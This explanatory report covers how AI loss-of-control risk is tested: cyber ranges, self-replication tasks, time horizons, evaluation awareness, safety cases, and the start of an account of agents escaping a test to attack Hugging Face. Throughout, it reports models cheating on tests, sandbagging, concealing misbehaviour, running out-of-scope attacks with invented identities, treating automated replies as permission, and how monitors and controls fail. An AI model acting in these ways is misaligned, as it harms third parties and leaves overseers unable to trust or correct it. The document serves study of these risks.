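To test whether a model could survive a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, a team might start with a harmful scenario in which an office manager closes an AI agent's account, but a copy of the agent is already running on a server she doesn't know about. The testers then work backwards to list what the agent must have done. It had to get a server, pay for it, move the necessary files there and start the copy.

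Testers turn each ability into a task whose outcome a program can check, and they run it in a closed environment so that the agent can't damage anything real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tests computer intrusion by hiding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated system. The model has to hack the system while staying within the scope and rules that AISI sets for each task.

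Testers usually set tasks at several scales. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes three that the firm used to test OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026. "Atomic challenges" are narrow tasks, while multi-stage scenarios require the model to plan a whole operation and recover when part of it fails. In the most realistic tests, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software in which nobody has planted a weakness.

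In the next step, elicitation, testers give the model suitable tools, clear instructions, and plenty of time and computing power, because a poor set-up could make it perform below its ability. They often switch off its safeguards too, since a refusal shows little about whether the model could do the task. When they do, the score measures what the model can do without safeguards rather than what an ordinary customer would get from it.

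Casper and Mindermann want every evaluation report to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. They also want testers to state the assumptions that connect the behaviour they observed to a risk. This would be an improvement, because without these details readers can't work out why two teams published different scores for the same model.

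A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. A few runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 2 runs out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If it succeeds in 12 out of 12, the rate is probably above 73%. AISI has released software that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

Scoring a test by whether a model finds a flag can be misleading, because the model may find it by breaking the rules. AISI looked for this in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five cheated in some runs. The rates in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* range from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI's staff read the transcripts of published capability tests by hand to keep cheating from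 inflating the scores. Cheating also provides some evidence of a model's propensity to take forbidden shortcuts, although the test is meant to measure its ability.

The team then compares the score with a capability threshold, if there is one, and someone decides how to respond. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. It still began releasing the model two days later, with additional safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, these include training the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The threshold concerned cyberattacks, and companies have no comparably specific one for evading human control.

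### What the tests have found

AI models' success rate on tasks testing the component skills for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The tasks took place in controlled environments, and AISI saw no model attempt anything similar spontaneously.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes earlier AISI tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on other tasks, and models of that time could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. In a separate laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Casper and Mindermann treat such results as early evidence about particular components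 rather than evidence that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

They are more worried about people who help agents. Some hobby projects already run agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. The owner of such an agent has deliberately solved two of the harder problems for an agent to solve alone, payment and computing power.

The usual measure of long autonomous work is the time horizon published by METR, an American research non-profit. METR gives models tasks, mainly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person four hours. It may finish much faster, so the horizon is not a measure of how long the model can run.

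In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. This is the latest usable measurement, but it is a lower bound. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, too few of which were long enough to show how much further the model could go. However, a horizon based on a 50% success rate overstates what a system could do if it had to avoid notice, since one failure might expose it.

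How quickly these abilities improve is at least as informative as their current level. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 safety report that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though agents still failed reliably on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. AISI found a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The February report concluded that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible, but later results have weakened that conclusion considerably.

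The clearest test results come from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended corporate network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, making it the second model to do so. At that time, no model had broken through a separate range that simulated industrial control systems.

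AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a much harder range that represents a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it.

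Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models worked without help. They formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They kept working purposefully for many hours, and GPT-6 Astra often did so for more than a day, but this was on one task with a definite end.

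The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and, for technical reasons, turned off one of the network's standard protections. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. Most importantly for control, it had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

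That is a large gap, because circumventing control means succeeding against people who are trying to stop the system. Zero Energy is strong evidence that models can gain unauthorized access, but much weaker evidence that they could keep it once someone noticed. But according to Help Net Security, AISI's report also noted that better tools or bigger budgets could improve the models' results, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

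OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The article also reports that the prime minister saw the findings before a speech calling for a clear line to keep people in control of AI.

AISI tested whether OpenAI models would use such skills against targets nobody had asked them to attack. It gave them a simulated security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside its scope. In the results from 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)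 explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI designed to block this activity, and that no live system was involved.

Some of these runs also involved deception. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to mislead software developers and posted comments that disputed accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

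Even after AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This makes it less likely that a simple misunderstanding of the ambiguous reply explains much of the model's behaviour. AISI says the main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

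At least part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% probably reflects greater skill rather than a change in propensity. A run counted as a completed attack only if the model attempted one and had enough skill to finish it, and GPT-6 Astra is much more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be right, because a model might behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise, where the task is to attack some targets but not others.

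### Why the scores don't combine into one risk figure

Suppose that escaping control takes five steps and that a model succeeds at each of them 60% of the time. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, the chance of completing all five is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

If a system has a 60% chance of passing each of five steps, and the steps are independent, then out of 100 attempts about 60 get past the first step, 36 the second and only 8 the last. But the steps may all depend on one underlying skill, such as noticing and correcting mistakes. In the extreme case, the same 60 attempts succeed at every step, so the chance of completing the chain is 60%, even though the score on each step is the same as before.

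The overall chance could also be lower than 8%. If attempts that did well at some steps did badly at others, perhaps because a fast approach helps with some steps and ruins the rest, then no attempt might complete all five. Five scores of 60% are therefore compatible with any overall chance from zero to 60%.

Averaging the scores makes this worse because it hides which tasks the model fails. A model that always succeeds at three tasks and never succeeds at the other two also scores 60% overall, but it can't complete the chain. This could easily happen with self-replication. A model might be excellent at finding servers and copying files, but get nowhere because it can't pass an identity check. If a person passed the check for it, that obstacle would be gone, but the model's average score would not show how much had changed.

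If the model can try each of the five steps twice without anyone noticing, and the tries are independent, its chance of success rises from 60% to 84% at each step and from 8% to 42% for the whole chain. If a failed try sets off an alarm, the model may not get a second. This difference depends on the monitoring, which the model's score doesn't measure.

Results from The Last Ones show that multiplying success rates on narrow tasks can greatly underestimate a model's chance of completing a long attack. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks. If each of the range's 32 steps had been that hard and independent of the others, the model would have completed the attack about once in 50,000 attempts. It completed the attack in two of ten attempts. The gap is unsurprising, because many of the steps were surely easier than the expert tasks and the model could try again when something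 failed. But a government that had seen only the narrow scores might have wrongly concluded that the model had almost no chance of completing the attack.

Testing the whole chain is better than multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Cyber ranges do this for intrusion, but nobody has built an equivalent for loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks split an attack into steps and give each one a probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this method does not work for loss of control. There is no agreed list of steps and no record of past catastrophes, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply reliable numbers. Even a perfect estimate of a model's ability would not account for its propensity or its opportunities.

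### Scoring motive, ability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, the November 2026 paper that borrowed from criminology, tries to get a useful overall score anyway. It measures three factors separately: misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. It uses 29 tasks to score 13 narrower aspects of these factors, such as power-seeking, cyber skill and deception. It then multiplies the three factor scores, on the reasoning that a model needs all three to be dangerous.

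The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17 on a scale from zero to one. These scores are low partly because the factors are multiplied together, so a model with 0.55 on each factor would score only 0.17 overall. The group included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which are older and less capable than the models that solved Zero Energy.

To test whether the scores were predictive, the team wrote 20 longer scenarios with 20 variations each. A model failed if it completed the harmful objective undetected by a second AI model that read a record of its actions afterwards. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores explained only about a third of the variation.

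The most useful findings are contrasts that a capability test alone would have missed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail in the scenarios, and the researchers trace the difference to evasion. Almost all the models were good at recognising their situation, with an average score of 0.71. Far fewer acted on it, with average scores of 0.21 for sabotaging controls and 0.18 for deliberately underperforming in tests.

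The researchers also used the scores to choose countermeasures for one model. They trained it on the motives where it had scored worst and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. Its average failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, and the training barely reduced its general ability. They did not try to lower the model's capability because that would have made it less useful.

A correlation across 13 models is weak evidence. The same team designed the component tasks and the scenarios, and built each scenario by combining aspects it had already scored, so some agreement between the two was likely from the start. In at least one scenario, the model's instructions called for the harmful act, so a failure there is as much evidence of obedience as of a misaligned goal. The monitor was an older model, GPT-4.1, and a better one would have caught more. For now, the framework is more convincing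 for finding a particular model's weak points than for predicting whether anyone will lose control of it.

### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

The framework places all three factors inside the model. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power would object that accidents often happen even when every part works as designed. Their best-known method for analysing such accidents is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), with its accompanying hazard analysis, STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI.

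In STAMP, a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when control fails to keep the process within safe limits. An analyst using STPA first lists the losses that people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the controllers, commands and feedback, looks for commands that would be unsafe if a controller gave them wrongly, too late or not at all, and works out how each could happen.

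In the office example, the manager is the controller, the agent's merging is the process, "stop" is a command and the monitoring log is her feedback. Suppose the log updates once an hour and the agent can merge the whole database in forty minutes. The agent does exactly what she asked and would stop as soon as she told it to, and the log is accurate. She can't prevent the damage, though, because she finds out too late. Testing the agent for deception or intrusion would not reveal the problem, but a faster log would solve it.

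Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods on a more serious case, an AI coding agent inside a typical frontier AI company. They reconstructed the company from public documents and assumed it had sensible safeguards, including monitoring and human review. They still found plausible ways the company could lose control of the agent. For example, the agent could do harm before an order to shut it down arrived, because staff needed time to see the alert and follow the response procedure.

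Safeguards could also weaken through a series of reasonable changes, without anyone deciding to weaken them. Staff might grant one exception after another to the agent's permissions and delete alerts that have never caught anything. The agent might write more code each month while the number of human reviewers stays the same. When the company installs a better model, its monitoring may still be tuned to the old one. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation before the code itself, so they check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether it is safe.

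The published safety policies identified someone with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with the authority to cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the companies has that authority. They recommend that companies regularly give auditors figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. These figures would be easy to collect, and a model evaluation can't provide them.

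These methods have limits. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's records, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occur or say which matter most. Their method for studying gradual drift assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards, an assumption that fails if an agent resists. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple arrangement with one controller and left open whether their approach would work for systems much more capable than today's. They also did not address whether anyone should build such systems.

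Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. To apply their advice about opportunity, they ask governments and companies to examine an AI system's deployment context (what it is for and where it is used), its affordances (the technical means it has) and its permissions.

For the records agent, the company would first ask whether its work affects anything critical, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the agent needs each affordance. Merging records doesn't require email, so the agent shouldn't have it. For each remaining affordance, the company would list everything the agent could do with it, including things nobody intends, and grant only the permissions the job requires. For example, it could let the agent mark two records as duplicates but leave deletion to a person. Hospitals, power companies and AI developers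 would have to be much stricter, because the same mistake could do far more harm there.

This is good practice whatever one believes about AI systems' goals, because it also limits the damage from ordinary malfunctions. Stix and colleagues think malfunctions would continue even if researchers solved misalignment completely. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access that a single malfunction or misaligned goal could cause a loss of control. Safety would then depend on preventing such a malfunction or goal from causing one indefinitely.

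Safety engineers and Stix and colleagues are right that the same model can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. But a company enforces an agent's permissions either by instructing the agent or by securing its own computers, and the AISI results cast doubt on both. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had excluded, and both Astra models broke through technical barriers that AISI had expected to hold for much longer. If a company carefully restricted its agent in 2025 and has since upgraded the model, the same restrictions may protect it much less a year later.

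## Can tests show that a system lacks the ability?

Tests can show that an AI system has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, which showed that it could do so under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, but it might have with better tools, clearer instructions or a larger budget. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

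### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers failed to elicit it. After the office manager closes its account, the records agent might fail to get back into the company's network if given an hour and a few basic tools, but succeed if given a day and somewhere to keep notes. The first result would be accurate, but it would depend on the set-up as much as on the model.

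For this reason, Casper and Mindermann regard the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They give examples of how much testing can miss. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. In a large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Neither example involves a system escaping human control, but in both the developers had good reason to find the faults first.

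A correct test result can also go out of date. People may connect an unchanged model to new tools, as they did with GPT-4. Future agents may also keep learning after release. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes a design in which one part of an agent works out a plan, and developers then retrain another part to do similar tasks without planning. A month after release, the agent might be rather different from the one that was tested.

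Casper and Mindermann nevertheless say that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. They did not base this judgement on a test of the whole ability. It seems to rest on the weaknesses that researchers can still see in the component abilities, and on a view of how many of those abilities a system would need. They describe loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Their judgement was reasonable for the models available when they published it in July 2026, but someone has to reassess it for every new model. Well-informed people can get such predictions wrong, as AISI did when it forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

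### What fifty clean runs can establish

Suppose testers put an agent through the same shutdown scenario 50 times and it never gets around the shutdown. Perhaps it can't, or perhaps the testers were lucky. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds in any one run. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

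If the true rate were above 5.8%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 50 clean runs. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be zero, but 50 clean runs can't rule out a rate of one in twenty.

With more runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so testers need about 3,000 clean runs to get it down to 0.1%. But a popular agent could easily do 10,000 jobs in a day. At a rate of 0.1%, that would produce ten events on average, and the chance of no events would be less than 1 in 20,000. To show that the average is no more than one event in 10,000 jobs, a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

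A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which a frontier developer can afford.

The harder problem is that the calculation holds only if the test runs resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. If the video-game agent that learned to go to a coin's usual location had collected the coin there in a million out of a million tests, the formula would have put its failure rate below 0.0003%. The agent would still have ignored the coin as soon as someone moved it. Extra runs reduce the role of luck, but they don't show how the agent behaves in conditions that the tests left out.

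Repeating a test many times also does not make up for poor elicitation. Running a badly equipped agent 3,000 times gives a precise estimate of how it behaves with that equipment, but not of what it could do with better equipment. The measured rate also reflects both ability and propensity, because a run can look the same whether the agent tried to resist the shutdown and failed or never tried. Testers can partly separate the two by instructing the agent to resist. A failure is then better evidence about its ability, provided that the agent did its best.

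### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that someone is testing it. This is worse than an ordinary difference between test and use, because the model can change its behaviour in response. It might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose that the agent in the 3,000 clean runs never resists when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only 300 of the runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to 1%, so 10,000 uses could produce 100 events instead of ten. If it recognises every test, the runs set no upper bound on how often it will resist in real use.

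Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that explicit evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. On the simple assumptions above, a recognition rate of 20.6% would leave about 2,400 informative runs out of 3,000 and raise the bound only to 0.13%. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, or start mentioning tests more often without getting better at recognising them. The rise is worrying, but nobody can use it to calculate how many test results were invalid.

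By 2026, evaluation awareness was preventing testers from drawing conclusions. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo tested Claude 4.6, the model showed so much explicit awareness of being tested that Apollo decided its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Good behaviour in those tests would have been little evidence of how Claude behaved elsewhere, though this doesn't mean that Claude was misaligned.

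METR (2026) found substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol that June, and saw the model reason about its environment. The model also had some obvious faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR was reassured that these faults were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

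On this view, a cleaner result can be less reassuring than a messy one, so neither result would count as good news. Researchers could check the tests themselves by training a model to misbehave in known ways and measuring how often testers who didn't know about the faults found them. A clean result would be much more reassuring if it came from tests that usually catch planted faults.

Recognising a test also does not always change what a model does. Almost all the models scored in the November 2026 framework were good at recognising their situation, but far fewer acted on it. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions the test with runs in which it doesn't, although this misses cases where the model recognises the test but leaves that out of its written reasoning. Casper and Mindermann also suggest removing the clues that reveal a test, which will probably get harder. A convincing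 imitation of a company needs years of consistent emails, colleagues who reply sensibly and a believable internet, and a capable model may need to notice only one mistake to recognise the test.

### One model, three scores

METR also struggled to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. On the usual software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, for example, it obtained hidden information about the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

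| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every seven months, that difference represents more than two and a half years of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

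How to score cheating depends on what the test is for. METR wants to know whether a model can do a piece of software work, and a model that cheats hasn't done the work. For someone worried about human control, though, getting around a test's rules is more relevant than completing the task honestly. Scoring cheating as a failure lowers the model's score for the behaviour that should cause concern. But it shouldn't count as a success either, because cheating on a long task doesn't show that the model could carry out a seven-week project. Testers should report cheating as a separate result, along with the abilities the model needed to cheat.

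METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the long-term trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model departs from it.

### Agents too capable to test

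In "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made the more radical argument that safety testing is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. According to a press summary of the article, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), they were mainly concerned with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for doing well. If people tell such an agent to maximise its reward and may later withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it.

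Written out in full, the argument about testing needs roughly these premises:

- the agent plans more effectively than people over long periods;
- it pursues a goal that people could later frustrate, such as getting reward;
- it can tell a test from a real chance to escape human control.

A test is uninformative if it gives this agent no real chance to escape, because the agent can recognise this and behave well until it has one. Giving it a real chance is dangerous because it may escape. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not permit developers to build such agents.

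Current models do not satisfy the first premise. They can work for many hours on a well-defined task, but nobody has shown that they plan better than people over months or years. According to the article, existing systems in 2024 did not have existentially dangerous capabilities, and it was very difficult to predict when that might change. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* suggests that better reasoning could eventually turn agents based on language models into long-term planners of this kind. The rapid growth of time horizons makes this more plausible.

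The second premise is partly true. Developers do train frontier models with rewards, but a model trained this way doesn't necessarily pursue reward. The coin agent, for instance, pursued a location. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks more like an attempt to get a high score, although METR notes that the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

Current models partly satisfy the third premise too. They often recognise tests, but this recognition often appears in their written reasoning, where a careful schemer would not reveal it. Tests of these models can therefore be informative, especially when they find bad behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

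But testing became dangerous before any agent satisfied all three premises. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not require superhuman planning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models.

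The argument also leaves out tests that use a fake escape route. If testers can build one that the agent takes for real, the test is both safe and informative. The main disagreement is therefore about how long testers can keep producing convincing fakes as agents improve, and no experiment has settled it. The argument is also weaker for component abilities, such as computer intrusion. Testers can measure that skill on an isolated network without giving the agent a real chance to escape, as long as the isolation works and the agent doesn't deliberately underperform.

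### Ways to get more out of tests

Developers could leave a safety margin by acting when a model reaches a level well below the one they consider dangerous. If a time horizon of a month would be dangerous and a company planned to stop at a week, it would have a margin of a little over a year, assuming that time horizons double every seven months. Disagreement over measurement could quickly use up this margin, as the three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares waiting for the dangerous level to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, where even a driver who knew exactly where the edge was could misjudge the brakes.

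METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. This kind of testing stops refusals from hiding an ability, but it doesn't help if the model deliberately underperforms or the testers have given it poor tools.

Researchers can also look inside the model, searching the numbers it computes for patterns that go with particular concepts. If they found a pattern that went with "this is a test", they could weaken it and repeat the test. Casper and Mindermann describe testing models after small changes to their weights or internal activity as one way to reduce the tendency to underestimate risk. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let the research company Goodfire examine the internals of its models, partly to monitor training.

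Examining a model's internals could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. But if researchers find no pattern of deception, that does not show there is none, because they may have looked for the wrong pattern. If they change the model to test it, they also have to show that the change did not damage the ability they wanted to measure. Casper and Mindermann conclude that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

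### Safety cases and the burden of proof

If tests can't settle whether a system lacks the ability, it matters who has the burden of proof. Usually, a tester looks for danger, and the developer carries on if the tester finds none. A safety case instead requires the developer to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer with 50 clean runs would have to explain why a 95% confidence upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate was low enough, and why the runs were representative of real use.

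Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. It thinks a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, with an argument that other people can check.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of less capable systems could argue that a system is unable to cause catastrophic harm. For much more capable systems, they would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities harmfully. Some developers have already had to give up the inability argument in particular fields. After OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, it could hardly base a case about human control on the model being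 bad at computer intrusion. It would have to argue that the model lacked some other ability, such as long-term planning, or rely on safeguards and alignment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

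OpenAI's guidelines address several weaknesses in testing. Developers would track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which they would block further progress. They would keep records of agents' activity that nobody could alter, and run live monitoring that could pause training automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts might learn to stop writing them down without changing its behaviour.

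Requiring the documentation before training makes sense because a safety case written just before release does nothing about an agent that escapes earlier. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's guidelines have the opposite gap, since they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. thezvi thinks that even following all the guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

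By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and decided to train frontier models without live internet access, because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. On 30 November, its leaders proposed requiring developers across the industry to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They wanted the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

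A safety case would still rest on assumptions that no test can fully check. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then state the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider intended use and set adversarial use aside. For the records agent, the boundary might enclose the model, its tools and the customer database. If the agent could rent a server or persuade another agent to help, that boundary would be too narrow. The conditions of use are also hard to state for a general-purpose model, because customers buy it for jobs its developer never thought of.

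Developers also have to assume that their safeguards won't all fail together. If three safeguards each miss one escape attempt in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand will get past all three. That rises to one in ten if the same skill defeats every safeguard.

In Apollo's work for OpenAI, a team of six was to spend four months from November 2026 assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims are negative, so they have the same problems as other negative results. The last is easier to check, because researchers can plant examples of subversion and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch nearly all of them, a clean record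 in internal use is good evidence, but this assumes that models cannot plan subversion without leaving signs in their reasoning. If that assumption is wrong, the clean record is much weaker evidence, and planted examples may not reveal the problem if they are easier to spot than real subversion.

Westover objects that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects confusing arguments, unprincipled judgements and commercial pressure to let companies continue dangerously with approval. This is a serious objection to relying on safety cases as they stand, but it assumes that auditors will approve unconvincing cases. If developers bore the burden of proof, they would have to stop training when they could not make a convincing case. Enforcing this would require someone with the authority to reject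 the case and the willingness to do so after a company had already spent billions of dollars on the model.

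## What have AI systems done outside their limits so far?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The test environment had no internet access, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

Two long accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It draws on about 1,300 records of agents' work and a copy of the messages the agents sent each other.

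### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. There are 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of them are impossible to solve in the intended way.

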